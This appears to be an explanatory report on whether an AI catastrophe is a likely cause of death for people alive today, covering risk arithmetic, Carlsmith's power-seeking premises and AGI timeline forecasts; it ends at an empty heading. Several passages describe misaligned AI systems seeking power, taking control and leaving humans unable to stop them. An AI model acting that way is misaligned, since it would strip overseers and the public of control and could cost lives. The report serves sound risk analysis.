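# AI catastrophe as a cause of death for people alive today

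## The claim and the terms it uses

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers believe that an AI catastrophe is one of the most likely ways for people alive today to die, and they rank it alongside causes of death such as heart disease, cancer and car crashes. They reason that advanced AI may arrive within the lifetimes of most people alive today and may then kill them.

In this report, advanced AI means either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though forecasters define it in different ways. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human across nearly all tasks. A timeline is a forecast of when either will arrive. A useful timeline gives a probability for each year, because a single date such as 2045 doesn't show the chance of arrival in the next few years, which is what an eighty-year-old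 most needs to know.

People can believe that AGI will arrive soon without believing that it will be catastrophic, or believe that it is dangerous but far off. Jerry Kaplan, who lectures on AI at Stanford, has argued that something like AGI may already exist. Yet in an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he calls the threat to human survival a "made-up risk" and compares it to aliens landing tomorrow. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Someone who expects AGI only in 2110 might think it very dangerous and still see no threat to anyone now over thirty.

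### Why future generations do not enter into it

Many people first meet the subject through longtermism, the view that how the far future goes is a leading moral concern of the present. On that view, human extinction is terrible above all because it would prevent the lives of countless people not yet born. Newcomers who hear the case in this form soon face hard philosophical questions, such as whether people who do not exist yet have a claim on us, and whether a tiny probability of an enormous loss should outweigh a certain smaller one. Sceptics call giving priority to the tiny probability "Pascal's mugging", because anyone could extort anything by naming large enough stakes.

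In 2022 a pseudonymous member of the effective altruism movement, whose followers try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, argued that newcomers can skip the longtermist case. If AGI will probably arrive within a reader's lifetime, and the chance that it ends in catastrophe is measured in percentage points rather than billionths, then the reader is in danger, and so are the reader's parents, children and friends. Ordinary morality already gives ample reason to care about that. Starting with longtermism doesn't save any work either, since someone who comes to care about the year 3000 still has to hear why AI in particular might go wrong. The writer used a forecast of AGI and an estimate of the catastrophe risk to compare the danger with British death rates for a 23-year-old man.

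The remaining moral premise assumes very little. It is a person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome matters through its effects on particular people, here the people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations can accept the whole argument and add to it.

Counting only people alive today changes which disasters matter most. A longtermist sees a vast difference between an event that kills 90% of humanity and one that kills everyone, because survivors can rebuild, but for someone alive today it is the difference between a 90% and a 100% chance of death. Pandemics and nuclear wars, which would probably leave survivors, therefore matter much more in estimates of personal risk than they do to a longtermist. A reader made this point to the writer in 2022, and the writer agreed that AI might well be the largest extinction threat without being as far ahead of other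 threats to one's own life.

Other readers objected to comparing death rates with the probability of an AI catastrophe at all. They argued that death rates come from counting people who have died, whereas the probability is a judgement about something that has never happened, and that putting both on one chart makes the guess look more reliable than it is. The writer replied that projecting death rates thirty years ahead also requires assumptions, such as no great medical advances and no major war, and that an uncertain estimate can as easily be too low as too high. That is a fair defence of making the comparison, but the result is still uncertain. If the estimate for AI could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, AI could be anything from a minor cause of early death to the dominant one.

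### How the claim reached the public

For years, mostly researchers discussed this. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused the leading AI developers of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

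Some people saw Hubinger's words as a publicity blunder, and others saw them as marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Marketing doesn't easily explain why he also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios points out that prominent figures in AI had been voicing similar fears for years.

The same week, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit. Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and made modern chatbots usable. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) noted that he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe. That made his alarm harder to dismiss than a lifelong pessimist's.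 He now wrote that if people built superintelligence without better ways of making it do what they intend, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and "most people could die".

Two months later he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. The transcript, Christiano's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), begins with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. A few minutes later he told the audience that for most people in the room "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident".

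Christiano almost certainly spoke the sentence on Monday 9 November, though press accounts disagree about the day. The Newsweek report that carried the sentence in its headline, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), dates his talk to Tuesday. But the sentence comes from the first lecture, which Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) dates to Monday. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) describes Tuesday's lecture as the second of three. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), a newsletter piece that quotes the lectures at length, also puts the first lecture on Monday night, although its subtitle gives Tuesday.

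The headlines also went further than Christiano had. Newsweek's changed "most people in this room" to "you". Wells's subtitle said that AI will probably kill most of us. Christiano had said it was "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or soon after it, and had also discussed the case in which people survive. He told the audience that he had no quantitative model and that any number was somebody's subjective opinion. The closest he came to giving a number was "something like a coin flip" for a takeover if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way, which he hoped they would not do. A week after the opening lecture, he was more definite about the first step of the claim. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he sees a one-in-three chance that, on the current trajectory, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within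 a year.

Hinton prefers a more everyday comparison. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* summarises an interview with The Guardian in which he said that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that the point of giving numbers is to convey that the risk is serious. Like the 2022 argument, the comparison describes a danger to the passenger, but a passenger can stay off the bus, while people alive today cannot opt out of the risk from AI.

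### Measuring a risk of death

Hazard is the probability that someone alive at the start of a year dies before it ends. If 1,000 people of the same age are alive on 1 January and three die by 31 December, the hazard at that age is 0.3%. National statistics offices publish the hazard at every age in life tables.

Cumulative risk is the probability of dying at some point over several years. It is less than the sum of the yearly hazards, because each year's hazard applies only to those who survived the years before. If the hazard is 10% every year, the risk over ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, rather than 100%.

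In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to an Infobae report citing Gizmodo. He called both figures personal judgements. A constant risk of 4% a year would give only 11.5% over three years, so his figures imply that the yearly risk rises after the first year.

Competing risks are causes of death that exclude one another. For example, a woman who dies in a car crash at 50 cannot die of cancer at 80. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI catastrophe were certain to kill everyone on Earth in 2056. It would kill nearly all of today's ten-year-olds but hardly anyone now aged 85, because nearly all of the older group would already have died of something else. An estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is therefore not enough to work out a person's risk of dying in one, which also depends on their age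 and when the catastrophe happens. This is why the date of AGI matters so much to the claim.

A life-year is one year of one person's life. The life-years lost to a death are the years the person would otherwise have lived. A woman who dies at 30 instead of at 80 loses 50 life-years and a man who dies at 78 instead of at 80 loses two, so in life-years her death equals 25 like his. Heart disease kills mostly old people, so a catastrophe that struck all ages alike would look worse relative to heart disease when measured in life-years than in deaths.

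### Extinction, existential catastrophe and takeover

Extinction is the death of every human. An engineered virus that left no survivors would cause it.

An existential catastrophe is an event that either kills all humans or permanently destroys most of humanity's prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI surveillance to crush every revolt forever would be an example of the second kind, even if the population stayed at eight billion.

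An AI takeover is a state in which AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens and people cannot stop them. Christiano says anyone, including Donald Trump, would be as powerless against such systems as an ordinary person is against the US military. A takeover might kill no one. For example, machines could run the armies and the power grid and ignore election results, but keep everyone fed. If that were permanent, most people who use the term "existential catastrophe" would apply it. Christiano thinks many deaths are reasonably likely, partly because people might be unable to keep the environment habitable, but he would also consider a takeover that killed no one a disaster, because it would end human self-determination.

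Mass death can also occur without extinction, takeover or, arguably, existential catastrophe. If a terrorist used AI to design a disease that killed half of humanity, and the survivors rebuilt, four billion people would have died. Estimates of existential risk leave such a case out, although each person now living would have had an even chance of dying in it.

Public discussion often blurs these distinctions by using the informal term p(doom), a speaker's probability that AI ends in disaster. Axios gives Hinton's 10–20% as a chance of extinction, but the 25% of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a chance that things go "really, really badly", so an average of the two would not be useful. Converting any such figure into a risk of death also requires the death fraction, which is the probability that a given person dies if the catastrophe happens. It is 100% for extinction, by definition,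 and could be anything from zero upwards for a takeover.

### What "most likely cause of death" can mean

The phrase has at least three readings, and the same beliefs about AI can make it true on one reading and false on another. In an invented example of 1,000 people aged 30, AI kills 30 over the next ten years and all other causes together kill 15. Over their whole lives, AI kills 100, heart disease kills 225, and other causes kill the remaining 675.

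Over a whole lifetime, AI is not the most likely cause of death for this group, because heart disease kills more than twice as many people. Ordinary causes eventually kill everyone whom AI does not, and AI ranks first only if it kills more people than any other single cause. The ranking therefore depends on how causes are grouped. Merging heart disease with stroke raises the number AI must exceed, and splitting cancer by organ lowers it.

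Over the next ten years, AI is the leading cause of death, killing twice as many people as all other causes combined. Still, 955 of the 1,000 are alive at the end. AI ranks first as much because people in their thirties rarely die of other causes as because AI is dangerous. For 1,000 people aged 75, the order would reverse, because ordinary causes would kill several hundred of them in the same decade.

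If someone dies young, which here means within those ten years, the probability that AI is the cause is 30 out of 45, or two in three. This is the same ten-year comparison with the survivors left out. Dividing every figure by the same total leaves the ranking of causes unchanged, but the number for AI rises from 3% to 67%. The 2022 argument used this conditional form, over thirty years, and its author warned that the choice greatly inflated the share for AI. A reader who takes "two in three" for the chance of dying in an AI catastrophe will overestimate it more than twentyfold.

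Christiano's sentence specified no time period and no condition about dying young, so read literally it is the whole-life claim. It is true only if a typical member of his audience is more likely to die in an AI accident than to die of heart disease, or of cancer, at any age.

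## How one person's risk is calculated

For AI to kill a particular person in 2040, say, AGI has to arrive in 2040, the person has to be alive to see it, its arrival has to lead to a catastrophe, and the catastrophe has to kill that person. Multiplying those four probabilities gives the risk for 2040. Doing the same for every year from now until some year T, and adding up the results, gives the person's risk of dying from AI by year T:

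risk by year T = the sum, over every year t up to T, of p(t) × S(t) × c × d

Here p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives in year t, S(t) is the probability that the person hasn't died of anything else by then, c is the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives, and d is the death fraction.

### What each term assumes

The values of p(t) add up to F(T), the probability that AGI has arrived by year T. They are probabilities as seen from today. In August 2022 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave a 50% chance that transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) would exist by 2040, and 60% by 2050. Her forecast therefore implies a 10% chance that it arrives in the 2040s. If it hadn't arrived by 2040, the chance of it arriving in the next ten years would be 20%, because 10 is a fifth of the remaining 50 percentage points.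 The formula uses the 10%, because its earlier terms already cover the cases in which AI arrives sooner.

S(t) comes from the Office for National Statistics' *National Life Tables, UK* for 2018–2020, which follows 100,000 hypothetical newborn boys through life at the death rates of those years. Of these, 99,133 reach 23 and 97,488 reach 41, so a man who was 23 in 2022 has a 98.3% chance of being alive in 2040. Multiplying S(t) by p(t) assumes that the date of AGI is unrelated to when he would otherwise die. That probably isn't quite true, because a world close to AGI might have better medicine or worse wars.

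Using a single number for c assumes that AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Someone unsure of c can enter an average, such as 8% if they think 1% and 15% are equally plausible, because the risk rises in proportion to c. Using a single d assumes that a catastrophe is equally likely to kill each person, although a diabetic who needs insulin would be in more danger from a collapse of supply chains than a healthy farmer.

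If there is a 2% chance that AGI arrives in 2040, c is 7.9%, and a catastrophe would kill everyone, the young man's risk for that year is 0.02 × 0.983 × 0.079 × 1, or about 0.16%.

The formula also puts the arrival of AGI and the catastrophe in the same year. If the catastrophe came ten years later, S would be his chance of being alive ten years after the arrival. The sum would also leave out arrivals in the last ten years before T, because the deaths would come after T. For a 23-year-old, such a delay mostly moves the danger to a later age, but most 85-year-old men would die of something else first, since only 16% live another ten years.

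### The inputs to the 2022 calculation

*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, 2022), which compared AI with British death rates, used this formula apart from an error in the survival term. The 23-year-old man in the comparison was the author. He took p(t) from Cotra, c from a report by Joseph Carlsmith, and the risk of dying from other causes from British life tables, and he set d to 1.

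Cotra's forecast came from her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". She estimated how much computation training transformative AI would take by comparing it with processes in nature, such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, she spread most of her credence over several such comparisons and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. Epoch AI gives the model's probability of transformative AI as 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

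These are dates by which someone could afford the computation. The AI could come later, if developers had the computers but didn't yet know how to build it, or earlier, if they found a method that needed less computation.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) estimated the probability that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

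He gave 65% to the first premise, that it would become possible and affordable to build AI that makes and carries out plans, understands what gaining power over people would let it do, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as hacking or military strategy. He put the chance of strong incentives to build such systems at 80%, since planning is useful for so much work. The other 20% was mainly for the possibility that collections of specialised programs would do the job instead.

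The third premise is that building systems that don't seek power against their makers' wishes would be much harder than building ones that do but look good enough to deploy. Carlsmith gave this a 40% chance. He thought developers would struggle to control the goals of systems they don't understand, but he also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems, and 50 years is a long time to work on the rest. If the first three premises held, he gave a 65% chance that some deployed systems would seek power in ways that did more than $1 trillion of damage in total, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. If that happened, he gave a 40% chance that the power-seeking would grow until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power, and a 95% chance that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe.

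Multiplying all six probabilities gives about 5%. But the first premise, at 65%, is a timeline, and the 2022 calculation already used one from Cotra. Including both would have counted the uncertainty about arrival twice. Without the first premise, the product is 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 7.9%, the value AISafetyIsNotLongtermist used for c.

Cotra's model and Carlsmith's first premise fit together fairly well because both are about when advanced AI becomes affordable to build. With a forecast of when developers will actually have built an AI that plans and pursues goals, the second premise would also be unnecessary, since the incentives to build one would evidently have been strong enough. The probabilities of the remaining four premises multiply to 9.9%.

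### The result

AISafetyIsNotLongtermist reported a 3.7% chance of dying from AI within 30 years, compared with 5.3% from what he called natural causes. The life table covers all deaths, including those from car crashes and suicide, so "other causes" is more accurate.

Dividing 3.7% by 7.9% shows that he used a probability of about 47% for AGI by 2052. Cotra's model reaches 50% that year. The difference is probably the model's small probability of AGI before 2022, which the sum leaves out.

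The 5.3% matches the share of men who die between 23 and 54 in the life table, where 99,133 are alive at 23 and 93,870 at 54. That span is 31 years because the sum includes both 2022 and 2052. Over exactly 30 years, the figure is 4.9%.

His total chance of dying in the period is 9.0%, and AI accounts for 41% of it. A British woman of the same age would face the same 3.7% risk from AI but only 3.2% from everything else, so AI would account for 54% of her total risk.

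A reader who goes by nostalgebraist found the slip in the spreadsheet. Unlike the column for other causes, the column for AI ignored the chance that the young man might already be dead. It therefore counted some futures in which he died in, say, 2035 and again in 2045, when AGI arrived. Nostalgebraist corrected the column, and AI's share fell only a little.

Accounting for the chance that the person dies of something else before AGI arrives makes little difference, because few people die between 23 and 53. If the probability of AGI is spread evenly over the period, the risk of dying from AI falls from 3.7% to about 3.6%. The risk of dying from other causes also falls, from 5.3% to about 5.2%, because AI could kill the person first. AI's share of the combined risk is still 41%. Leaving out these corrections would have been a serious error for someone aged 70 in 2022.

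### Which way the simplifications push

Setting d to 1 makes the risk from AI too high. Carlsmith's catastrophe is the permanent loss of human power, and he points out that AI systems might gain control largely by peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services. The 95% in his sixth premise is the probability that losing power would ruin humanity's long-term prospects, not that anyone would die. A personal risk of death is better calculated by dropping that premise, which leaves 8.3%, and multiplying by the probability that a given person dies if AI takes control. If that probability were one half, the young man's risk from AI would fall to about 1.9%.

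On the other hand, Carlsmith's estimate leaves out some ways AI could kill people. It covers only AI that seeks power for itself, so it excludes a dictator or terrorist who uses AI as a weapon. It also excludes disasters that people bring under control. On his numbers, if such AI is affordable, there is a 21% chance that misaligned systems do more than $1 trillion of damage, and a 60% chance that humanity keeps its power if they do. The 7.9% therefore excludes a 12.5% chance of a very large disaster that may well kill people.

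The 7.9% was also out of date. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen from 5% to more than 10%. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist published his calculation two months later but used the older figures. Carlsmith gave only the new total, so the new value of c depends on which premises he had changed his mind about. If his probability for the first premise stayed at 65%, c would be more than 15%. Even if it rose to 100%, c would be more than 10%.

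Keeping c the same for every arrival year probably makes the 30-year risk too low. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist expected c to be substantially higher if AGI came soon, because researchers would have had less time to learn how to make it safe. His sum stops in 2052, while Carlsmith's estimate covers AGI arriving as late as 2070, so the sum includes only the earlier, more dangerous arrivals.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence gives people more time to make it safe but also exposes them for longer to other dangers, such as synthetic biology, that a superintelligence might remove. By this argument, delay lowers the total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with all the others, and raises it if not. The other dangers belong in the formula's S(t), but a life table based on deaths in 2018–2020 doesn't account for engineered pandemics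 or nuclear wars.

AISafetyIsNotLongtermist at first assumed that the risk from catastrophes other than AI was negligible. A reader then estimated a 0.39% chance per year of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, and a 50% chance that a British person would die in one. From these figures, the reader calculated that nuclear war was slightly more likely to kill the young man over 30 years than all ordinary causes combined, but acknowledged that others' estimates were much lower. Leaving out other catastrophes barely affects the 3.7%, but it makes AI's share of early deaths too high.

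Holding death rates fixed could make the estimate of AI's share too high or too low. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist expected death rates to fall as medicine improved, especially if AGI were near and sped up biology, which would lower the 5.3% and raise AI's share. So far they have risen slightly for men of his age. The Office for National Statistics' *National Life Tables, United Kingdom* for 2021–2023 gives 5.6% over the same 31 years of life. A new calculation could use *Past and projected period and cohort life tables* (2026), an official British publication with projected death rates for each year up to 2074, instead of assuming that a man who turns 50 in 2049 will face the death rates of 2020.

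The table below changes one thing at a time for the same man over the same years. The row for a ten-year delay counts only AGI that arrives by 2042. The probability used for that, 31%, is a linear interpolation between the model's figures for 2030 and 2050.

| Change to the calculation | Death from AI | Death from other causes | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 5.3% | 41% |
| Survival counted for both | 3.6% | 5.2% | 41% |
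| Catastrophe kills half of people (d = 0.5) | 1.9% | 5.3% | 26% |
| Catastrophe comes ten years after AGI | 2.5% | 5.3% | 32% |
| Death rates of 2021–2023 | 3.7% | 5.6% | 40% |
| Nuclear war added, on the reader's figures | 3.7% | 10.9% | 25% |
| Carlsmith's revised total, first premise still 65% | over 7.2% | 5.3% | over 57% |
| AISafetyIsNotLongtermist's preferred inputs | about 15% | 5.3% | about 74% |

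### Counting only early deaths

The decision to count only deaths before 2053 affects the headline figure more than any of these changes. Nostalgebraist objected that a figure such as 41% shouldn't motivate anyone, because the same method would make buses look like a bigger problem than Alzheimer's disease. The method would suit only someone who cared about staying alive until 2052 and not about any later years.

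AISafetyIsNotLongtermist largely accepted this. He agreed that self-interest was not a good reason to work on AI safety, mainly because one person can do so little to change the risk. But he thought dying young was much worse than dying old. He wrote that someone who escapes Alzheimer's will soon die of something else, while someone his age who avoids being hit by a bus probably has another 60 years. He had wanted to make people feel that the danger was real and present.

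He is right that early deaths are a greater loss, but the 41% doesn't measure that loss. It counts a death at 24 the same as a death at 52, and doesn't count a death at 55 at all. Counting life-years would serve his purpose better and wouldn't need a cut-off.

Without the cut-off, AI's share is far smaller. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist noted that over a long enough period his risk from other causes would approach 100%, while his risk from AI would approach 7.9%. The 7.9% figure is too high, because it assumes that AGI will certainly arrive while he is alive. Cotra's model gives a 22% chance that it won't arrive before 2100, when he would be 101, and he would probably die before many of the later arrival dates. If the model's remaining probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2100, his lifetime risk from AI is about 5%.

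### The author's own numbers

AISafetyIsNotLongtermist used published estimates because he wanted to show what mainstream views in his community implied. His own guesses were a 25% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI is built, and a median date of 2040 for AGI. He said these would put his risk of dying from AI well above his risk from natural causes, and the arithmetic supports this. By 2040, his risk from AI would be 12.5% (half of 25%), against 1.8% from everything else.

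Extending this to 2052 requires a guess about the years after the median. A month after he wrote, Cotra moved her median to 2040, with a 60% probability by 2050. Combining her revised forecast with his 25% for c gives the 15% in the table. Raising c from 7.9% to 25% triples the risk, while replacing Cotra's old forecast with her new one raises it by only about a quarter.

He also thought that the published estimates might be much too high. He argued that almost nobody outside the effective altruism community had seriously analysed when AGI would come or how dangerous it would be, so the estimates came from people already inclined to worry. His own 25% may also be too high for this reason, since he worked on AI safety.

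## When advanced AI might arrive, and how much the date matters

The 2022 calculation gave AGI about a 47% chance of arriving by 2052. Forecasters now disagree widely. Some think AI could automate all office work before 2028, while the median expert on a large panel expects AGI in 2050, if it comes this century. They disagree partly because they are predicting different milestones, and AI that can replace programmers will probably arrive before AI that can replace everyone.

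### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The researchers gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

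When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, however, the 50% date was 2098, compared with 2042 for every task. Both dates can't be right, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in wording and definition explain part of it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the previous round, has the same problem, with 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. Someone who is 20 now will be 36 in 2042, but would be 92 in 2098 and probably dead.

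Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and their answers are nearly two years old. The sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find its respondents. Employees of those companies see new systems first and make many of the shortest forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a bias in the other direction, since people who go into AI research may be unusually optimistic about what it can achieve.

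### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute published its most recent AGI forecasts, from April and May 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

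Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

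The risk formula uses F(T), the unconditional probability that AGI has arrived by year T. Multiplying the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century by the 50% chance that, if it does, it arrives by 2050 gives an F(2050) of about 40%. The same method gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, F(2056) is about 48%. With the 2022 value of c, a young person's risk of dying from AI over the next 30 years would then be about 3.8%, close to the 3.7% in the original calculation.

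Multiplying medians is only a rough method, because an expert with a typical answer to one question may have an unusual answer to the other. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving this century. If the more confident experts also expect it sooner, their chances of arrival by 2050, assuming it comes this century, might be 90%, 50% and 10%. Multiplying each expert's two answers gives F(2050) values of about 86%, 40% and 3%, with a median of 40%. If the timing answers are reversed, the values are 9.5%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%. The medians of the separate answers are 80% and 50% in both cases, so multiplying them gives 40% each time.

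This matters because the panelists disagree a lot. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the forecasts comes from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Someone who trusted all the panelists equally would want the average of their values of F(2050), which could be well above or below 40%.

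The institute's question probably also produces later dates than a safety forecast should. Most panelists might not agree that AGI exists until years after it is built. AI could also be dangerous before then, because a system that was superb at hacking and planning but poor at interior design would not meet the definition.

The experts may also have underestimated how fast AI is improving. The institute asked them how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase the experts had expected by the end of the year had already happened.

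### The forecasts for 2027

Some of the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and improves extremely quickly.

The group forecasts when AI will reach several milestones, some short of AGI and one beyond it. The Automated Coder is AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The superhuman AI researcher is AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, so it exceeds this report's definition of AGI.

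In August 2026 the group published a simple method for estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the factor at 2 at the time, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and estimated that the factor would be about 20 when the Automated Coder arrived. The part above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. But nobody knows the starting factor precisely. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 would require almost nine doublings and push the date back to about spring 2030.

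The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts often. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

The largest change followed a METR report on 5 November. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that its models' combined scores on a set of tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the rates as about 29 points a year against 15, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the ratio. METR guessed that AI now accounts for roughly 80% of the speedup. On that guess, AI would be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, since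 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's response, came out five days later. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Lifland and colleagues now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

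They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive. If AI's judgement about which research to pursue keeps improving at its recent rate, the date is July or September 2027. Extrapolating AI company staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, and extrapolating Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by AI gives late 2027. Their full model, using only the simulations that match METR's estimate, gives a median date of February 2027.

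This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data comes from one company. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the methods will be wrong for the same reason. Kokotajlo had also said in August that he was more confident because three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, but less than three months later the group was looking for what had gone wrong with its model.

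Others who take the same evidence seriously are less sure about 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming no attempt to slow down. The 2027 forecasts are about when a particular AI will arrive, but he points out that people also use "timelines" for when humans can no longer change the outcome and for when everyone is dead.

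They also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, as does Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. These forecasts are useful for deciding whether to slow down, but a person's actual risk depends on whether a slowdown happens. For example, if AI able to do all white-collar work has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 40% chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond then, the overall probability that it arrives before 2028 is 30%.

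### Reasons to expect later dates

The best evidence against the 2027 forecasts comes from OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that in November the company published richer data than METR had been able to, and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure. Its staff still found AI valuable, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth a day. If AI were nearly doubling the speed of AI research, one would expect to see this at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Either Anthropic uses AI much better, or something else explains much of its acceleration.

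METR's estimate is also uncertain. According to 凤凰网, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about how hard the test questions are, and 1.1 would mean that little had changed. METR concluded that growth in the computing power used for training couldn't explain the acceleration, but Anthropic removed the supporting evidence from the public version, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. The 80% is a guess, and METR thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

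Recent progress has also depended on enormous increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue. If investors cut funding or companies couldn't build data centres fast enough, AI would improve more slowly. Researchers also mostly measure AI on simulated tests with clear goals, and its effects are harder to find in data on real work. Even AI that was excellent at research might not cause runaway acceleration, because progress could also require more computers or experiments that take a long time.

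Some researchers think present methods can't produce AGI, but that doesn't always mean they expect it to arrive late. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, in which 52.4% said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. In the same small survey, 66% said AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least some must hold both views.

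In August Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, expected AI to come somewhat later than the group's model implied, because a shortage of training data could slow progress and the model might contain undiscovered mistakes. An earlier model's forecast for a milestone similar to the Automated Coder was December 2028. Lifland had guessed 2030, and by August he thought his guess looked better. His colleague Halstead lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, because he suspected that AI's technical skill might grow faster than its reliability and judgement, which would then hold it back.

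These are good reasons to give substantial probability to dates after 2030, but weaker reasons to be confident that AGI is decades away. Even if OpenAI's result is typical and AI research has barely accelerated, progress would continue at roughly its earlier rate, which was fast enough for researchers to move their 50% date five years earlier between the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

### How much the date changes the risk

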